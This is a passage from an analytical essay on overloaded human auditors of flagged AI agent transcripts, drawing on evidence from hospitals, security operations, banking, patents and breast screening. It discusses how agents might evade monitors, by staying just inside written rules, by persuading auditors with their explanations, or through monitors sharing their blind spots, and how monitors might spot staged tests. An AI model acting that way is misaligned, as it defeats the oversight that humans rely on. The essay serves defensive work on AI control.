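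The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). They compared each examiner's work before and after successive promotions. According to Naito's summary, examiners searched less after a promotion, granted more applications, and issued patents of lower average validity.

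Promoted examiners also have more experience, which could make them quicker to recognise a good application. But experience builds gradually, while the time allowance drops on the day of the promotion, so a sudden change in behaviour points to the allowance. More experience should also have made the additional patents better, but they were worse. This evidence is still weaker than a randomised trial, because the office chooses whom to promote.

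Less time made examiners more lenient, not just more error-prone, perhaps because rejecting an application takes the extra work of finding grounds and writing them down. Dismissing a flag is usually less work for an auditor than escalating it, so we should expect hurried auditors to dismiss too many. The bias could go the other way in a team where escalating takes one click and dismissing requires a written reason.

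Naito gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and a figure for patents wouldn't show how many minutes an auditor needs for a transcript. The amount of work per case also varies enormously. In one of Naito's examples, one application has three claims and ten pages, while another has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. A count of applications doesn't reflect this difference, and neither would a target of 50 transcripts a week.

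### What carries over to AI audits

| Field | Load on people | Share of cases that matter | Effect on judgment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 187 audible alarms per bed per day | About 11% of the checked rhythm alarms were true | Slower responses after many needless alarms | A busy shift could explain both |
| Computer security | 13,764 alerts a day for nine people | About 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks | 83% of verdicts correct in a test of 12 people | Each figure comes from one centre |
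| Banking | More reports each year as fines rose | Unknown | Fewer US prosecutions, but more good reports in Italy | Prosecutions may fall for other reasons |
| Patents | Fewer hours per application after a promotion | Bad applications are not rare | Less searching, more grants, weaker patents | A promotion changes more than the hours |

Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts a week come to about 14,300 a day, very close to the 13,764 alerts at Illinois. Of these fields, only computer security resembles AI monitoring in how rarely real cases appear. Nurses hear true alarms every day, and patent examiners see bad applications all the time, so neither job shows what happens when an auditor goes months without a real case. At both the coronary unit and Target, alerts from separate sources went to the same people.

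A nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, but an auditor may have to read a transcript covering more than a day of an agent's work. The reading time makes an audit more like a patent examination, so the finding about shorter allowances is especially relevant. An audit may also resemble the investigation after a successful attack, which averaged 53 days in the Illinois incidents with known dates.

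Hospital evidence is also a poor guide to an agent that adapts to its auditors, since patients don't try to avoid setting off alarms. Money launderers do, by splitting large deposits into amounts just under the $10,000 that triggers an automatic report. The attackers at Target disguised their program as a legitimate software product and moved the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with the day's traffic. An agent could adapt in similar ways without planning to, if its developer trained it on the auditors' verdicts.

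US law leaves the word "suspicious" vague partly so that launderers can't work out what is safe. In AI auditing, a precise written rule makes it harder for an agent to sway an auditor with its explanation, but an agent that learns the rule can stay just inside it. One compromise would be to give auditors firm rules for the clearest harms and also have them read some transcripts that break no rule.

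AI companies have a large advantage because they can replay a case. A nurse who misses an alarm can't go back and answer it, but a company can give the same transcript to a second auditor a month later, or rerun the agent from the moment before the flagged action. It could also copy Drew's method by having trained people check a random sample of several thousand flags against a written protocol. These checks depend on complete records. To reduce the number of alerts, the monitor at Illinois merged repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and dropped the list of machines scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of the later alerts. They recovered many more targets from the centre's connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

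## Tests of ways to relieve the load on auditors

Researchers have tested several ways to relieve overloaded auditors, but almost always with AI models or radiologists standing in for the auditors. Other remedies have only been proposed.

One widely used remedy is to let software approve or block commands instead of asking users to approve each one. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company marketing article, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This remedy does little for the researchers who read flagged transcripts afterwards, who need a better way to choose what to read.

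### A gate that picks what to audit

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses cheap, fixed rules to decide when to run an expensive auditor. Some rules match a single action, for instance by the text of a command. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, the auditor examines the action together with the steps that led up to it, and can block it. The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not a person.

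The test used 149 recorded runs in which older models did office tasks. Of these, 81 were harmful and 68 harmless.

| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Model audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Gate with its starting rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned gate cut the number of audits by about 71% and halved the false positives, but it also missed more harmful runs. To tune it, another copy of the model rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, learning from earlier mistakes. Without this tuning, the gate lost more than half of the catches and saved little.

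The 71% saving is in computing, since no people took part. For human auditors, the number of flagged runs matters more. In the 100,000-run example, auditing every action would flag about 11,800 harmless runs a week, and the tuned gate would flag about 5,900. A team that can read 600 flagged runs a week, chosen at random, would see 0.4 harmful runs without the gate and 0.7 with it. The gate catches fewer harmful runs, but this hardly matters when the team can't read most of the runs it flags. If the team could read every flagged run, auditing every action would be better, because the team would see 8.2 harmful runs a week instead of 7.3.

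But this advantage is based on very few runs. The false positives fell from eight runs to four, which could easily be chance. On a separate set of validation runs, tuning doubled the gate's false-positive rate, from 12.1% to 24.2%. And 14 of the tuned system's 59 catches happened only because the model's provider refused to process the transcript, which counted as a flag. Without those refusals, the catch rate could be as low as 55.6%. The word "silently" in a request for regular screenshots caused one refusal. Treating a refusal as a flag is a sensible precaution, but someone would have to read each of these cases.

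The tuning also had the wrong goal for a team with few auditors. Zhang and colleagues accepted new rules only if they raised

score = catch rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost ÷ original audit cost)

This gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate, which is reasonable for the tuning set, where half the runs were harmful. But in 100,000 runs with ten harmful ones, raising the catch rate by one point catches an average of 0.1 more harmful runs, while raising the false positive rate by one point adds about 1,000 false flags. A company could use the same method with a much heavier penalty on false positives.

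### Half as many readings of mammograms

The best evidence that software can relieve human experts comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious spots for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

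| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with about the same rate of false positives. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings instead of 2.4. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, which it did.

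Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years, although some may have been dangerous later. An audit team could similarly overestimate a filter's benefit by counting the extra harmful runs it finds instead of measuring how much it reduces damage.

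Whoever sets the threshold for a second reading decides how much work is saved. If a share d of examinations gets a second reading, radiologists do 1 + d readings per examination instead of 2, which saves (1 − d) ÷ 2 of the work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. By this formula, the saving would be 45%, which is close to the actual figure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists savings of 38% to 63% in different programmes and makes the same point about the threshold.

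The trial is not evidence for filters like Anthropic's. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software only decided which ones needed a second radiologist, whereas Anthropic's pipeline discards nearly all flags before anyone looks at them. An agent and its monitor may also be versions of the same model, while tumours have nothing in common with the software that searches for them.

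### Checking what the filter discards

Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A filter with such a blind spot becomes a single point of failure, because every monitor's flags pass through it. Adding monitors or improving auditors wouldn't help, since the case never reaches the auditors. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the gated system missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the records listed by number without the button's text, so no rule could have distinguished a dangerous click from a harmless one.

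One safeguard is to have people read a random sample of the cases that the filter discarded or that no monitor flagged. Its big advantage over every other check is that nobody has to guess in advance what the missed harm looks like. But it finds missed harm very slowly when harm is rare. In the earlier example, Anthropic's filter discards about 99,460 flags a week, of which 12 are harmful. Someone who reads ten discarded cases a week will find a harmful one about once in 16 years.

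If auditors read 500 randomly chosen discarded cases and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.6% of the discards are harmful (the general rule is 3 divided by the number of cases read). There could still be nearly 600 harmful cases among the discards each week. Random samples can therefore reveal that a filter has broken down completely, but not that it loses a dozen harmful cases a week.

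Spot checks of discarded cases work much better if the filter records its reason for each discard. Suppose all 12 harmful cases are among 200 that the filter dismissed as routine clean-up of old computing jobs. An auditor who reads ten of those 200 has a nearly even chance of finding at least one harmful case. A team could check a few reasons each week, starting with those that cover the most damaging kinds of action. Unflagged runs have no recorded reasons, so a company would probably need a slower and more expensive model to search a sample of them first.

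### Planting known cases

A seeded test directly measures how much gets past reviewers. Airport security has used this method for years. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that screeners watch. The software records which images contain a fictitious weapon, so it can score every response. US clinical laboratories must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

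Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same across all agent activity. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already done part of this by planting failures in real agent transcripts to test the blocking monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. But nobody has published such a test of the people who review the flags, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

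*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a variant that uses real cases. One group of reviewers first judges past cases with plenty of time, and then another group judges the same cases at normal working speed. The difference between their judgments shows how much harm the team misses because of its workload. This test doesn't show what reviewers miss even with plenty of time, so a company would need planted flaws as well.

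### How many seeds it takes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new review screen has raised its auditors' catch rate from 70% to 80%. At the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, the number of seeds that auditors must judge before the change, and again after it, is about

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² = 290

If the company only wants to check one team against a fixed standard of 70%, about 150 seeds are enough to detect that a team with a true rate of 80% is above it. With 50 seeds, the margin of error is around 12 points either way, which is too wide to tell 80% from 70%.

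These are large numbers for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week. If five of the 50 are seeds, collecting 150 verdicts takes 30 weeks, and the comparison of the two screens takes more than two years. If half are seeds, the comparison takes about 23 weeks, but the team reads only 25 real cases a week.

Planting seeds at the start of the pipeline requires many more of them, because most never reach an auditor. If the monitors flag 90% of the seeds, the filter keeps 40% of those, and auditors read everything that remains, only 36% of the seeds reach an auditor. The company then has to plant about 800 seeds in each period to get its 290 verdicts.

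It also has to record where each seed stopped. If the company knows only how many seeds the whole system caught, an improvement in the auditors from 70% to 80% appears as a rise from 25.2% to 28.8%, which takes about 2,400 seeds in each period to detect. The company should still publish the overall rate, since outsiders can use it to see how much harm gets through, but it needs to know where seeds stopped to know what to fix.

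### When people or models suspect a test

Pistillo and colleagues concede that seeded tests probably overstate how much real harm a company catches, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Suppose auditors recognise a fifth of the seeds as staged and catch 90% of those, but only 65% of the rest. The test would then show a catch rate of 70%, though the auditors would catch only 65% of real harm.

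A partial solution for human auditors is to run the test all the time. An auditor who knows that some of each week's cases are seeds, but not which, has no reason to be more careful on one day than another. Permanent seeding may also improve the audits, since people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. If auditors can't distinguish seeds from real cases, they will take the same extra care with both. The company can check this by asking auditors, after each verdict, whether they thought the case was a seed. If they guess better than chance, the seeds need to be more like real cases.

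Models are harder to deal with because a company can't make a monitor forget the many staged breaches it saw in training. A monitor that recognises staged breaches could do well on seeds but badly on real harm. The same could happen if the company produces its seeds by telling an agent to misbehave, because the agent's explanations may be less convincing than those of a model that misbehaves unprompted. Replaying real incidents avoids some of these problems, but few such incidents exist, and auditors may have read about the famous ones, which may also be in the models' training data.

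Neither kind of seed covers a harm that nobody has thought of, so the slow random samples are still worth some of the auditors' time.

### Slowing the agents down

A company can make the agents wait instead of helping auditors keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian non-profit Gradient Institute wrote for the country's industry department, proposes capping each reviewer's load separately for each level of risk. The company would track how old the oldest requests are, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

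Nobody seems to have tested this on a real audit team, but queueing calculations are encouraging. In the earlier example, reducing the flow from 594 flags a week to 540 cut the average delay from 28 hours to under three. A company might therefore avoid most of the delay by slowing its agents by a tenth when auditors are near capacity.

A load limit depends on the number of flags, which a company can reduce without slowing any work. A manager whose agents are idle will want to raise the monitors' thresholds, which clears the queue but leaves more harm unflagged. A single monitor that produces many false positives could also halt everyone's work. A load limit therefore needs a rule that only people outside the delayed project can change a threshold, and perhaps another that a monitor's own team must handle any sudden surge in its false positives.

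Naito proposes a stricter cap for patent offices and similar institutions, on the hours that reviewers spend rather than the number of cases. If the cap is 100 hours a week, an unusually heavy case uses up more of the 100 hours, and the reviewers finish fewer cases. They never have to hurry to meet a quota. Unfinished work carries over:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + hours of work admitted − cap

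(or zero, if that is negative). The backlog still grows without limit if the admitted work exceeds 100 hours on average, so the institution also has to restrict what it admits.

Naito's full design limits submissions per person and scores each submission for how much work it will cause. The score uses only things software can count, such as pages and claims, and anyone whose submission scores too high must use a slower route. A company could score agent runs the same way, by their length and the number of commands and files changed. Nobody has yet checked such a score against actual review times.

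Naito simulated the design 100,000 times, with growth rates drawn from assumed ranges, to estimate how long it would keep work within capacity. In the median case, work exceeded capacity in year 5 with more hiring alone and in year 8 with the full design. The design lasted longer than hiring alone in 91% of the simulations. This result depends heavily on how long the score keeps working, since applicants will learn to write submissions that score low. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the design outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations.

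The three years are also only a delay before the institution has to start turning work away or letting it pile up. In the median simulation, half of the demand exceeds capacity by year 10 even with the full design, compared with 82% under hiring alone.

In a more hopeful variation, each case takes no longer to review than it does today, and limiting the number of cases is enough to keep work within capacity for all 30 years simulated. An AI company can limit how many runs its agents start far more easily than a patent office can turn away inventors. But agents are doing longer tasks, so review time per run will probably rise unless summaries or better search tools keep it down.

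### Where a second reading pays

Having two people judge each case independently takes the most staff time of the remedies here. It is also one of the best tested, though again the tests were in medicine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in programmes that use this method reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, during a shortage of radiologists.

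Even double reading misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that screening with two readers found about 70% to 72% of cancers. In the Swedish trial, double reading found 73.8%. If the two readers missed cancers independently and a flag from either was enough, each would need to catch only 49% for the pair to reach 73.8%. Radiologists presumably catch more than that, so they must miss many of the same cancers, including some that are invisible on the image or that grew after the screening.

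The alternative to a second reading is usually a first reading of another case. Suppose each auditor recognises 70% of harmful cases. A first reading then catches 70% of whatever harm a case contains, and an independent second reading catches another 21%. The second reading is worth more only if

chance that this case is harmful ÷ chance that the next unread case is harmful > 70% ÷ 21% = 3.3

If two thirds of each auditor's misses come from shared blind spots, as in the earlier example, the second reading adds only 8.75 points and the ratio must be at least 8.

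Some cases easily pass this test. In the example with three independent monitors and 600 audits a week, about 39 runs have two or more flags, and they contain 8.96 harmful runs. Reading them all twice raises the number of harmful runs that auditors recognise from 6.3 to 8.2. To make time, the team has to skip 39 of the runs with a single flag, and so misses about 0.01 harmful runs. Even with the shared blind spots, the second readings gain about 0.8. So a team that ranks all its flags jointly can double-read the top of the list, much as the Swedish software did with mammograms, but shouldn't double-read everything.

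AI could also serve as the second reader. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, a news report on another Swedish study, describes one radiologist with AI as on par with two radiologists, with fewer false positives. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, a far larger trial that has just begun will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images.

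For AI audits, a second model that judges the transcript would cost far less than a second person, and its critique may also help the human reader. But it's more likely than a second person to make the same mistakes as the first monitor. A second person seems most valuable when all the automated readers rated a suspicious action harmless based on the agent's explanation.

### Two people by law

Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national law considers this check disproportionate, *Article 14* allows exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the most serious uses.

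The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems.

Article 14 is a poor model for auditing agents because it reduces false alarms rather than missed harm. If two people each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and they err independently, they will both confirm only 1% of them, which protects people whom the software has mistaken for criminals. But if an AI company required two auditors to agree before stopping an agent, either of them could drop the case, as in Target's escalation chain. To reduce missed harm, the company should require two people to agree before they clear a dangerous-looking case, and let either of them stop the agent.

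Either way, the rule helps only if the second person judges the case independently. Someone who sees a colleague's signature and has 30 more cases to finish may well just add their own. The word "separately" in the Act is therefore important, and a company could enforce it by hiding the first verdict until the second is in.

### Giving each case to the right auditor

A company can also get more from the same auditors by changing who reads what. Learning to defer trains software to decide which cases to settle itself and which to pass to a person. Newer versions, such as the fatigue-aware system described earlier, also account for how much work a person has already done.

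Matching cases to auditors' strengths doesn't require machine learning. Suppose a team must judge 100 harmful cases, 60 involving network access and 40 involving deleted data, and each of its two auditors has time for 50. The first recognises 90% of the network cases and 60% of the deletions, and the second recognises 80% and 70%. If they split both types evenly, they catch 77 of the 100. If the first takes only network cases and the second takes the remaining ten plus all the deletions, they catch 81 in the same number of hours.

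Somebody has to know these rates, but measuring the differences between just two auditors on two types of case would take about 1,100 seeds, or more than four years at five a week. A small team would do better to start by assigning cases according to its members' past work, for example by giving cases about deleted databases to someone who has run a database.
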